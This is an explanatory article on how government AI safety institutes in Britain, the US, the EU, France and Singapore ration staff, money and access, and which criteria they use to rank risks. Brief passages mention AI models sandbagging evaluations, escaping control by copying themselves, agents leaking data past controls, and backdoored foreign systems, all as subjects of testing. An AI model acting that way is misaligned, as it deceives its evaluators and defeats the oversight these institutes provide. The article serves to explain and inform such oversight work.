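# How AI safety institutes decide which risks to work on

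## What do AI safety institutes do, and what must they ration?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. It works mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, around an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and other governments followed. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). No institute has enough staff or money to study every way AI could do harm, so each must choose which risks to work on. A government may be late to notice a risk that no team is watching.

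The British institute grew out of a Foundation Model Taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, renamed that September and soon afterwards turned into an institute, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). Japan set up its own in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues treat the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" because all three are technical government bodies that have a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and cannot regulate. In May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network for AI safety, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Australia had no dedicated body at that point but has since announced one.

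### Testing without the power to forbid

Araujo and colleagues describe evaluations as central to the first-wave institutes' work. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. To study cyber misuse, for example, evaluators might have a model try to break into a practice network and record how far it gets. Some evaluations also involve people, such as uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model.

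*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the institute the job of evaluating advanced systems, carrying out basic safety research, and passing information between companies, ministries, academics and other governments. It also states that the institute is "not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. If the institute's staff find that a new model gives real help to someone planning an attack, they can tell the company and ministers, but the company still decides what to do about the launch.

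An AI safety institute tests AI systems and may help draft a standard, but it cannot require anyone to meet it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on CAISSI, contrasts this with car safety, where the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then sets national standards.

The European Union's AI Office is the exception because it enforces a law, the EU's AI Act, and also has a safety unit that does much of what an institute does. *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, a 2024 post from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, said the office would be able to investigate breaches, demand documents on training and testing, and restrict or withdraw a model that posed a serious systemic risk. Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the European Commission,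 which houses the office, has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

The difference affects how freely each body can choose its work. The AI Office must supervise a whole market, and a statute sets its duties. An institute with no legal duties towards particular companies or harms can, in principle, drop one line of work and start another within months. It therefore has more say over its priorities, though ministers and legislators still set its mandate and budget.

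### The scarce resources

Money is the easiest resource to count, but it is hard to compare across institutes. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. Narayan (2026), the British minister for AI, also cited over a hundred technical experts in an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. In the United States, the spending agreement that Congress approved in January 2026 allows "up to" $10 million for the American centre, according to the text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. That money is part of at least $55 million for AI research and measurement at the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

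| Jurisdiction | Latest figures, with dates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff (2026) | AI Security Institute; Narayan |
| United States | Up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026; around a dozen staff (October 2024) | Federal Budget IQ; Araujo and colleagues |
| Canada | C$50 million pledged in the April 2024 budget | Schwartz Reisman Institute |
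| European Union | €46.5 million to set up the AI Office (2024) | Araujo and colleagues |

Only the British and American figures are yearly, and the American one is a maximum. The Canadian and European sums are one-off commitments, and the European money went to an office that must also enforce a law. The British staff figure leaves out the policy, operations and strategy teams, so it understates the size of the whole institute. The figures support only one comparison fairly well, between Britain and the United States. ABC News puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. That gap may widen, since HM Treasury promised the British institute a further £120 million in October (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

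Several people in Washington think the American figure is far too low. Representative Jay Obernolte, who is sponsoring a bill to write the centre into law, has said that it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* coverage. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had advanced the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to the House's budget leaders in April, with 25 co-signatories, to ask for more money for the centre. A tenfold rise would change what the centre could attempt, but it would still have to choose. The British institute has roughly the budget Obernolte wants and still describes its work as a list of selected research areas.

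Specialist staff are harder to get than money. Institutes pay public salaries and recruit from the same small pool as the AI companies, and *AI Safety Institutes* notes that the British institute opened a San Francisco office to be nearer to it. A researcher who can judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen is correct will not be much use next month on a test of hacking skills, so hiring for one risk domain (a class of harm that an institute treats as one field of work) commits the institute to it for some time. An institute can lose that expertise quickly when staff leave. CAISSI has lost staff, and its director was dismissed in April 2026 within days of his appointment. His successor stayed a few months, and ABC News reported in November that the centre still had no permanent head.

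Safety institutes need computing power because evaluators have to run models many times, often on long tasks, and because research on safety methods may involve training models too. The AI Security Institute has priority access to a national programme of supercomputers worth more than £1.5 billion. Other researchers also use these machines, and priority access gives little indication of how many hours the institute gets.

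Money cannot buy access to unreleased models at all. Outside the EU it depends on the companies' consent. The British institute reports that leading companies now give it models before release, but the Schwartz Reisman Institute described critics in 2024 who thought the voluntary approach had won it very little cooperation. Access also comes in grades:

- With black-box access, testers send a model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer would. With white-box access they can also inspect its internals.
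- A company may hand over a model before or after the final training that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. The earlier version is better for finding out what the model is able to do, and the later one for finding out whether the refusals hold.

*AI Safety Institutes* argues that ordinary access through a company's programming interface may not be enough for a thorough test. An institute may therefore have the staff for an evaluation but not the access to run it properly.

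Access to classified knowledge most clearly distinguishes a government body from a university or a private testing firm. To tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is dangerous, someone has to know the correct answer, and the state keeps some of those answers secret. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it founded the institute partly because only governments can run evaluations that draw on such knowledge. But secrecy slows the work. Only people with clearance can do it, and institutes cannot freely share the results across borders, which makes it harder for two countries to divide a set of tests between them.

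Institutes must also ration time. They have no say over when a model launches, so they can't set the deadline for pre-deployment testing, which is testing done before a model's public release. Any tests that staff can't finish by then must wait until the public has the model. Later testing is still useful, and the British institute does it, but it comes too late for the developer to fix a fault before anyone can exploit it. Results also go out of date quickly, because a finding about one model may not hold for its successor, which may be only a few months away.

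### Three kinds of decision

Institutes do most of their rationing when they decide which risk domains get a standing team. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology named four areas for early testing: abilities that could help criminals and attackers, effects on society such as bias and threats to privacy, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively constrain an AI system. The AI Security Institute now gives a longer list of examples that includes cyber misuse, human influence and societal resilience (how well a society can absorb a harm and recover from it). A team takes time to build because it needs recruits, test software and working relations with the companies, and a domain that starts without one may have nobody to argue for it when the next budget is set. Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts object to choices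 of this kind, saying that the first institutes specialised too narrowly and risked neglecting fairness and bias, or national competitiveness.

With each new model, evaluators must also decide whether to test it, which tests to run and how deeply. A set of automated questions may take hours, while an uplift study may take weeks or months because it needs volunteers, a supervised task and a comparison group. The American centre's assessments listed by NIST include one of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the centre could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission, but only after its release. An expert who spends two weeks on such a model has less time to test an American model that is still awaiting launch.

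An institute also decides which outside research to pay for. The British institute can spend more than £15 million on grants. Grants let an institute use skills it lacks and does not want to hire permanently, but its staff still have to choose among the proposals and judge the results.

Institutes also consider factors other than harm when making these decisions. In March, NIST (2026) gave five focus areas for the American centre, including the spread of AI through the US economy and the tracking of competition with China. Staff also spend time on standards, such as the centre's draft guide to evaluating uplift, on which NIST is inviting comments until February 2027. All of this work takes staff time away from testing, even if a good guide later saves other testers far more time than it took to write.

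### The terms of the comparison

People who argue about these choices use a few key terms, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. Suppose an institute has room for one more project and must choose between two risks. The first is that criminals use cloned voices to steal £20 from each of five million people. The second is that an attacker uses an AI model to plan a poisoning that kills ten people.

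*Severity* is how bad a harm is for the people it affects, including whether anyone can undo it. Losing £20 is a nuisance, and a bank can refund it. The poisoning is as severe as a harm to one person can be.

*Scale* is the total harm if the risk comes about, roughly severity multiplied by the number of people harmed. The fraud would cause £100 million of harm. To compare that with the attack's ten deaths, somebody has to put a monetary value on each death, and the ranking depends on that value. At £5 million per death, the attack's total is £50 million, half that of the fraud, but at £20 million per death it is £200 million, twice that of the fraud.

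*Stakeholder reach* is how many people, and how many different groups, a harm affects. The fraud ranks much higher on reach because it affects millions of people of every age, as well as the banks that refund them. Reach doesn't measure how badly the harm affects each person, so ranking by reach can give the opposite result from ranking by severity.

*Likelihood* is the probability that a harm occurs within a stated period. Two experts who both say "5%" may disagree widely if one means over a year and the other means over a decade, because a 5% chance each year, if the years are independent, amounts to about 40% over a decade.

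*Expected harm* joins two of these:

expected harm = likelihood × scale

If the fraud has a 90% chance of happening this year and the poisoning has a 5% chance, then at the higher value of £20 million per death, the expected harm is £90 million for the fraud (0.9 × £100 million) and £10 million for the poisoning (0.05 × £200 million). The fraud's expected harm is now nine times as large, although the poisoning would do twice the damage if it happened.

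That still does not settle where the money should go. *Marginal value* is the harm averted by the next unit of money or staff time spent on a risk:

marginal value = fall in expected harm ÷ extra money spent

Banks and police already work on fraud, so suppose that another £1 million from the institute would cut the expected losses by half of one per cent, averting £450,000 of harm. Nobody has yet tested how much the model helps with poisons, and the same £1 million would pay for a test that leads the developer to close the gap, cutting the yearly likelihood of a poisoning from 5% to 2%. That averts 0.03 × £200 million, or £6 million. On these numbers, spending the money on the poisoning risk averts about thirteen times as much harm as spending it on fraud, even though the expected harm from poisoning is only a ninth as large.

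Different numbers could reverse the answer, and the estimate of what the extra million would achieve is usually the least certain. It is even less certain for an institute that cannot block a model's release, because the value of its tests depends on whether a company changes its safeguards or a ministry prepares a response. The institute must guess whether that will happen before it commits the money.

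Published sources do not use these words consistently. Many risk scales use "severity" to mean total harm, so an event scores higher as deaths or financial losses increase. In the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which many companies follow when they assess their effects on people, "scale" means the gravity of the harm, "scope" means the number of people affected, and "severity" is a judgement that takes in both, along with whether the harm can be put right. The voice-cloning fraud could therefore score high on "severity" in a risk register that counts total losses, but low on "scale" in a human rights assessment.

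## Which criteria have institutes published?

Several institutes have published criteria for choosing risks, usually in a sentence or two and without weighting them. The criteria with the widest backing are in the *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes released on 20 November 2024. The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

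### The Network's joint statement

Most of the statement is about how to assess an AI system's risks well, for example by being open about methods and repeating assessments as systems change, but one passage covers which risks to assess. Members agreed that assessments may concentrate on "prioritized risk domains", and that a range of stakeholders, including subject experts, should help define those domains. Institutes can rank the domains by several criteria, "including their severity, likelihood of occurrence, or the level of societal resilience".

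This wording commits the members to very little. Because of the "or", an institute could rank risks by severity alone or by likelihood alone and still be consistent with the statement. In the previous section's invented example, an institute using severity would start with the poisoning, and one using likelihood would start with the voice-cloning fraud. The members did not define severity, so one institute could read it as harm to each person and another as total harm. They also agreed that each member would "retain flexibility" to adapt its assessments and trade-offs to domestic frameworks.

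Societal resilience is the least familiar of the three criteria. The members did not say how it affects priority, but presumably a domain deserves more attention where society is less able to cope. For example, a ransomware attack does less damage to a hospital that can switch to paper records within the hour. But the criterion overlaps with the other two. If analysts account for the paper records when they estimate the harm from the attack, resilience has already lowered the severity score, and lowering the priority again for resilience would count it twice. An institute can avoid this by scoring the harm as if there were no defences and then adjusting for them, or by scoring the harm that remains after the defences have worked and leaving resilience out.

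The members also wanted assessors to consider the views of companies, civil society, academics and governments, and to involve people the risk may directly affect. A bank's fraud team and a group of virologists would probably rank the two risks in the example in opposite orders, and the members gave no rule for how an institute should settle such a disagreement.

Since then the Network has said more about how to test than about what to test for. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) set out four areas of joint work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. An institute could pursue all four on any risk. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share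 best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The members met in San Diego that month and agreed on several principles of testing, such as setting clear objectives, reporting uncertainty and considering different languages and cultures. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists "What should evaluators prioritise?" among the questions they left open. They also left open whether evaluations should use risk models, which are theories of how what a test measures could lead to harm. Evaluators cannot turn a test score into an estimate of the likelihood or severity of harm without such a theory, so an institute without risk models would find it hard to apply the 2024 criteria.

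The Network completed its first guide to best practice in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests that software grades, often using another language model. It says evaluators should first decide why they are running a test, and gives assessing the risk of cyber misuse as one possible reason, but leaves the choice to them. It also warns that automation can push evaluators towards whatever is easy for software to score and away from what they want to know. The same pressure could lead an institute to favour risks that are easy to test for, without ever having judged them more important. Software can mark a thousand multiple-choice questions on virology in minutes, whereas a study of whether people become dependent on chatbots needs volunteers and months of observation.

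### Britain's three factors and six domains

The fullest public account comes from Britain. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists three factors in the choice of research areas, introduced by the word "including", so there may be others:

- whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security;
- whether the most advanced AI capabilities make the risk particularly worse;
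- whether a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver the solutions.

Under the first factor, a risk must be severe and affect many stakeholders unless it threatens national security. Applied strictly to the earlier example, this rules out the voice-cloning fraud, which is widespread but mild. The poisoning is severe but affects only ten people, so it would qualify only as a national security threat, perhaps because a terrorist was behind it. Elsewhere in the agenda, the institute describes its domains as risks that could cause severe and widespread harm "and pose threats to national security". With "and" instead of "or", a risk must meet both conditions, and far fewer risks would. The difference shows how loosely the institute drafted the criteria, since it probably did not intend a change of policy.

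Under the second factor, a harm that criminals can already cause with a search engine should rank below one that needs a frontier model. The institute's crime researchers follow this logic when they look for cases where a model gives significantly more help than the internet or the dark web already does. The third factor is a form of comparative advantage, which is what an institute can do better, relative to its other work, than companies, regulators or universities can.

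The institute does not list likelihood among its factors. It refers to harms that risks have the "potential" to cause, which can include very unlikely ones. It comes closest to considering likelihood when it says its list of domains may change as it gathers evidence from governments, society and the national security services on the "severity and prevalence" of emerging risks. But prevalence usually means how common something already is. Police can count cases of fraud, but a catastrophe that has never happened has a prevalence of zero, however likely it is.

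The agenda gives six risk domains:

- *Cyber misuse*: people use AI to carry out or support attacks on computer systems.
- *Dual-use science*: people misuse systems that are highly capable at scientific tasks, which also have beneficial uses.
- *Criminal misuse*: people use AI to support other crimes.
- *Autonomous systems*: AI systems escalate out of control, or take harmful actions without meaningful human oversight.
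- *Societal resilience*: risks emerge as AI spreads and interacts with the economy and society.
- *Human influence*: people or companies use AI to manipulate, persuade or deceive others.

The institute was also exploring ways to help combat child sexual abuse material. It withholds the details of its work on dual-use science and says it cannot publish the full scope of its research.

The institute does not explain how it got from the three factors to the six domains. Cyber misuse clearly fits the factors, since an attack on a power grid could hurt many people and threaten the state. The fit is harder to see for societal resilience, which the institute began working on in 2025. Its topics include overreliance on AI, unstable markets and changes in employment. These could affect millions of people, but the harm might be gradual, and most of it has only an indirect link to national security.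 (Resilience is the name of a domain here, whereas in the Network's statement it is a criterion for ranking domains.) The resilience team also has a criterion of its own, which is to concentrate on the sectors that matter most to people's lives, especially where people encounter AI in ways they cannot control or consent to. An AI system that helps decide benefit claims would therefore take priority over a chatbot that people choose to use, even if the two made equally harmful mistakes.

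Within a domain, the institute has a more systematic way of choosing experiments. Its researchers sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and look for the steps that lack evidence. One sketch concerns an AI agent working inside an AI company that must not leak sensitive data. The argument depends on three claims:

1. Testers have drawn out the agent's full ability to steal the data.
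2. The controls on the agent work at least as well in real use as they did in testing.
3. The developers have made cautious assumptions when predicting the probability of a leak.

If the second claim has the weakest support, the next experiment should compare the controls in testing and in use. The method helps a team decide what to do about a risk it has already chosen, but not whether data leaks deserve more staff than fraud.

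Britain has also come closest to naming risks it will not work on. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that the institute's name would change from "safety" to "security". According to Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, the new remit explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI and data policy research body, warned that this could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". Ministers excluded bias when they set the institute's remit, partly for political reasons, and nobody published a comparison of bias with the risks that stayed in. One could still defend the exclusion under the institute's second factor, because quite simple software can discriminate too.

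### "Demonstrable risks" in the United States

The U.S. Department of Commerce set the American centre's criterion in 2025, when it turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the centre the job of leading unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". NIST now calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but has kept the phrase "demonstrable risks" and the three examples.

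The department did not define "demonstrable". It could mean that a risk counts only once it has caused harm that someone could document, or that it counts once evaluators have shown in a test that a model has a dangerous ability. The examples suggest the second meaning, since evaluators can test what a model knows about nerve agents before any attack has happened.

Either way, the word sets a standard of evidence, which differs from an estimate of likelihood. Suppose a trial shows that help from a model doubles a novice's chance of making a toxin, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The trial demonstrates the risk, but the likelihood of an attack also depends on how many people try, which the trial doesn't measure. If ten people try each year, independently of one another, the yearly chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 1% to about 2%. If a thousand try, it rises from about 63% to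 about 86%.

Experts can also agree that a risk is likely when no evaluator can demonstrate it by testing a model, as might happen if most economists expected a certain disruption to employment. A focus on demonstrable risks keeps an institute from speculating and gives companies findings they can check, but it also tends to exclude risks without a good test, even when they are likely or severe. Loss of control is a borderline case. The American examples don't include it, but "such as" implies that the list is incomplete. The British institute already tests for the abilities a system would need to escape control, including with 50 tasks related to copying itself across the internet.

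The American government had earlier used a longer list. In November 2024 NIST announced a taskforce to coordinate research and testing across federal agencies, known as TRAINS, in these areas:

- radiological and nuclear security;
- chemical and biological security;
- cybersecurity;
- critical infrastructure;
- conventional military capabilities.

The three examples from 2025 are narrower, although neither list was meant to be complete. Besides that instruction, the Department of Commerce told the centre to assess foreign AI systems for backdoors and malign influence, to follow international competition in AI, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported in December 2025 that the centre was expanding to carry out seventeen tasks from the White House's AI Action Plan.

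By March 2026 the centre described its work almost entirely in terms of national advantage. The five focus areas in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) include supporting the adoption of American AI abroad, helping to deploy it securely and protecting it from adversaries. Secure deployment could cover much safety work, but none of the areas is a risk domain such as biosecurity, and the update does not show how the centre ranks biological risks against cyber risks.

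### The European Union's four required risks

The EU has published the most definite list, but it is a list of what companies must assess. The European Commission (2025) released a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, to help companies comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool, so a company may choose another way to comply. Companies that sign the chapter on safety and security agree to assess four risks for each of their most advanced models:

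- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as help with making a weapon;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

Signatories must also look for risks beyond these four that their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, gives major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples. Companies estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk they identify, then decide whether it is acceptable. The Code therefore uses two of the Network's three criteria, but companies apply them to one risk at a time and can do so without ranking the risks.

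The AI Act limits which risks count as "systemic" by tying the term to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to the reach or the foreseeable harm of their effects. But neither the Act nor the Code specifies how the AI Office should divide its staff among the risks. The office will have to check how companies handle the four risks, which gives it a reason to keep expertise in each, but it could still assign ten people to cyber offence and one to manipulation.

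Staff of the office have written about a narrower question, which is how much testing a regulator may demand once it has picked a risk. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, wrote in a personal capacity, together with outside researchers. They start from proportionality, the principle of EU law that a public measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced, and apply each part to an evaluation:

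1. An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, pick up changes in ability, relate to the particular harm and follow sound methods of measurement.
2. It is necessary if no other evaluation provides as much information at a lower burden, counting both money and interference with the company's business.
3. It is balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the information gained. The regulator should take account of the current estimate of the probability and severity of harm, and of how confident it is in that estimate.

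When nobody has estimated a model's risk yet, one published suggestion is to use early signs such as its training data, whether the developer has released it openly, or how many people might use it. The model's reach then serves as a proxy for its risk until better evidence is available.

Their worked example concerns an attacker who uses AI to find unknown flaws in open-source software. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval, a cheap test that shows the model the section of code containing a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack. If the model passes, the regulator could require BountyBench, which is closer to the conditions security experts work in, and then CyberGym, which covers more flaws and appears to cost the most. An institute could use the same sequence to spend most of its own time on models that pass the first test.

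The approach works only if a model that fails the test really lacks the capability. Evaluators who prompt a model badly may underestimate it, as NAAIMES warns in its guide. A model might also underperform on purpose when it detects a test (sandbagging), which the AI Security Institute has made a research priority. In either case, evaluators relying on the low-effort test would stop too early. Mougan and colleagues ask evaluators to stop only after a convincing and unambiguous failure, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They accept that choosing the final balance takes a "normative judgment", even when the science is good.

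### France, Singapore and the value of a result

France's institute, INESIA, has offered an answer to the question that the Network left open in San Diego. It brings together the national cybersecurity agency, a computer science research institute, a government centre of digital expertise and LNE, the national testing laboratory. LNE (2025) describes INESIA's purpose as ensuring national security in AI and building the public trust needed for wide adoption, aims that could justify work on almost any risk.

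According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA recommends that evaluators with limited time, computing power, access and expertise first ask what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. INESIA then advises them to start with light testing and go deeper only where they find a signal.

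Under the French criterion, evaluating even a severe risk has little value if nobody will act on the result. A modest risk may still be worth a week's testing if a poor result would lead a company to add a safeguard. The criterion is close to marginal value because it concerns what the work would change. However, an institute that followed it rigidly would neglect risks that no decision-maker yet takes seriously, even though early research is one way officials come to take a risk seriously.

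The Network's joint statement contains a milder version of the same idea, since members wanted assessments that could directly inform measures to reduce a risk. The British agenda also lists three ways research should have an effect: informing governments, shaping international standards and helping AI companies fix faults.

Singapore's published priority is testing the applications built on AI models. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that much research examines models, whereas people use applications, and argues for more investment in testing the applications. This affects which risks get attention, because some faults appear only in the finished product. For example, a hospital's chatbot might give dangerous advice because it draws on an outdated drug list, and no test of the underlying model would reveal that. Japan, South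 Korea, Canada and Australia are members of the Network and share its three criteria. India has announced an institute but does not belong to the Network.

### The criteria side by side

The table compares the statements described above. A dash means the statement does not give the criterion as a reason for choosing or assessing a risk.

| Criterion | Network | UK | US | EU | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
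| Severity or scale | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Likelihood | Yes | Prevalence only | – | Yes | – |
| Stakeholder reach | – | Yes ("widespread") | – | Yes, in the AI Act | – |
| Societal resilience | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| National or public security | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Link to the most advanced capabilities | – | Yes | – | Yes, in the AI Act | – |
| Government best placed to act | – | Yes | – | – | – |
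| Demonstrable risk | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Result would inform a decision | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |

Security is the most common criterion, followed by severity. Likelihood is less common, even though expected harm depends on it as much as on scale. Societal resilience appears only in the Network's statement, demonstrability only in the American instruction, and the government's special role only in the British agenda.

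The institutes agree more on which domains to prioritize than on the criteria for choosing them. Britain, the United States and the EU all prioritize cyber misuse and chemical or biological weapons. Britain and the EU also both list loss of control and manipulation, but only Britain treats criminal misuse and societal resilience as separate domains. Different criteria may lead to the same few risks, since a biological attack would rank high on nearly any test of severity or security. Officials may also have settled on the domains first, influenced by the same experts and summits, and written the criteria afterwards. The published documents are consistent with both explanations.

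None of these documents gives weights for the criteria or scores for the domains. The EU's estimates of likelihood and severity come closest, but companies produce them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The documents also don't list the risks that an institute considered and rejected. Britain names two excluded subjects, bias and freedom of speech, but gives no scores for them. An outsider therefore cannot check whether an institute applied its own criteria or work out which risk narrowly missed selection.

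Secrecy explains part of this. According to Britain's AI Security Institute, Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible about evaluations, combined with "selective disclosure", which would let evaluators withhold material such as test questions on weapons or methods for defeating safeguards. The risk of misuse is a good reason to hide the content of a test, but it applies less clearly to the weight an institute gives to severity or likelihood. An institute could argue that a public ranking would show attackers which risks the government watches least. The British institute cites only the "sensitivity of our work".

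## How are the likelihood and severity of AI harms estimated?

Analysts can estimate the likelihood of a familiar harm by counting past cases. If burglars break into 2,000 of a city's 100,000 homes each year, a typical home's chance of being burgled next year is about 2%. Counting helps much less with the harms that worry AI safety institutes most, because few of them have ever happened. Suppose that nobody has deliberately caused an epidemic in the past 50 years. If the true probability were 6% a year, the chance of going 50 years without such an epidemic would be about one in twenty. If it were 1% or 0.01% a year, 50 years without one would be more likely than not. The record therefore makes 6% doubtful, but it is too short to distinguish 1% from 0.01%, a difference that might affect an institute's priorities. The record also covers only attackers who had no frontier model to help them.

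Severity is hard to estimate for similar reasons. Natural epidemics give some idea of how many people an engineered one might kill, but no past event resembles a loss of control over an advanced AI system. Analysts therefore combine several kinds of evidence, most of which help with only one part of the estimate.

### Where records exist

Counting incidents helps most with cyber misuse. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo that followed a meeting of experts, gives two reasons. Organisations already report attacks, so analysts have a baseline for measuring change. Small harms should also appear before large ones, because attackers will be able to use AI against poorly defended systems before well-defended ones.

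Incident records help institutes estimate how often attacks occur and how much damage each one does, but they rarely show what AI contributed. If reported break-ins rise by 20% in a year, part of the rise may come from AI, part from attackers who would have succeeded without it, and part from victims who have become more willing to report. Records are also available only after the harm has occurred, which is too late for a catastrophe that an institute hopes to prevent.

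### Breaking a harm into steps

A threat model sets out who might cause a harm and what would have to go right for them. With one, analysts can estimate an event that has never happened from steps about which they know something. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a simple form for a biological attack:

risk = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from a successful attack

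Analysts calculate an attack's chance of success by estimating the probability of each step, assuming that the earlier steps have worked, and multiplying the results. For example, a hypothetical attack might require finding reliable instructions (10% likely), getting the materials (10%) and doing the laboratory work (1%). An attempt would then succeed one time in 10,000. If an AI model raised the chance of finding reliable instructions to 90%, an attempt would succeed nine times in 10,000. Success would still be unlikely, because the physical steps would be as hard as before, but the risk would be nine times higher. If a successful attack would kill a million people, the change would add 800 expected deaths per attempt.

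Simply multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make an attack look harder than it is. If attackers have two independent ways to get the materials, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. An analyst who enters 10% for that step underestimates the risk.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the approach to hacking and separates three effects of AI: attackers may succeed more often, launch more attacks, or take on larger and better defended victims. A test of hacking skill mainly helps estimate the first and third effects, so an institute that relied on it could miss a large increase in crude attacks.

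*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to put numbers into such a model. Analysts first estimate the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then choose measurable signs of how much AI could help attackers, such as scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and ask experts how a given score would change each part of the model. Finally, they run a simulation that repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible values for the total risk.

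A threat model shows analysts which quantities they need, but they still have to find the values elsewhere. It also covers only the attacks that somebody has thought of.

### From a biology test to an attack

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on a test of troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. A capability test like this informs only the estimate of how much help a model could give, and Caputo and colleagues point out that the score is a minimum for that help.

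Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, works out what else an analyst must know before the probability of an attack changes. He considers attacks in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, engineer a virus and cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. His model needs six quantities:

1. how many people there are at each level of scientific training;
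2. what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory;
3. what share the police or other obstacles would still stop;
4. how many would try in a given year;
5. how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic;
6. how many people the epidemic would kill.

The biology test gives only indirect evidence about the second quantity, because someone in a laboratory still has to turn the model's answers into working procedures. Evaluators would need a different test to find out whether a model also helps attackers plan and avoid detection. No test of a model can measure how many people would try. Caputo and colleagues suggest turning to governments for that number, since they are better placed than AI companies to study malicious groups. They think safety institutes should supply companies with this sort of information.

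Righetti then supposes that AI models enable a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also help with planning. On his central estimates, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. The probability rises sevenfold rather than elevenfold, like the number of capable people, because most of those who gain the ability belong to groups he judges less likely than trained biologists to attempt an attack. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

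These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher probability runs from 0.15% to 13%. The lower end equals his central estimate without the extra help from AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed his model, and their median estimates were a little lower, at 0.1% without the extra help and 0.6% with it. All these figures assume that nobody adds new safeguards. If the developer trains the AI model to refuse dangerous requests, and users can't get around the refusals, its passing the biology test may change the probability very little.

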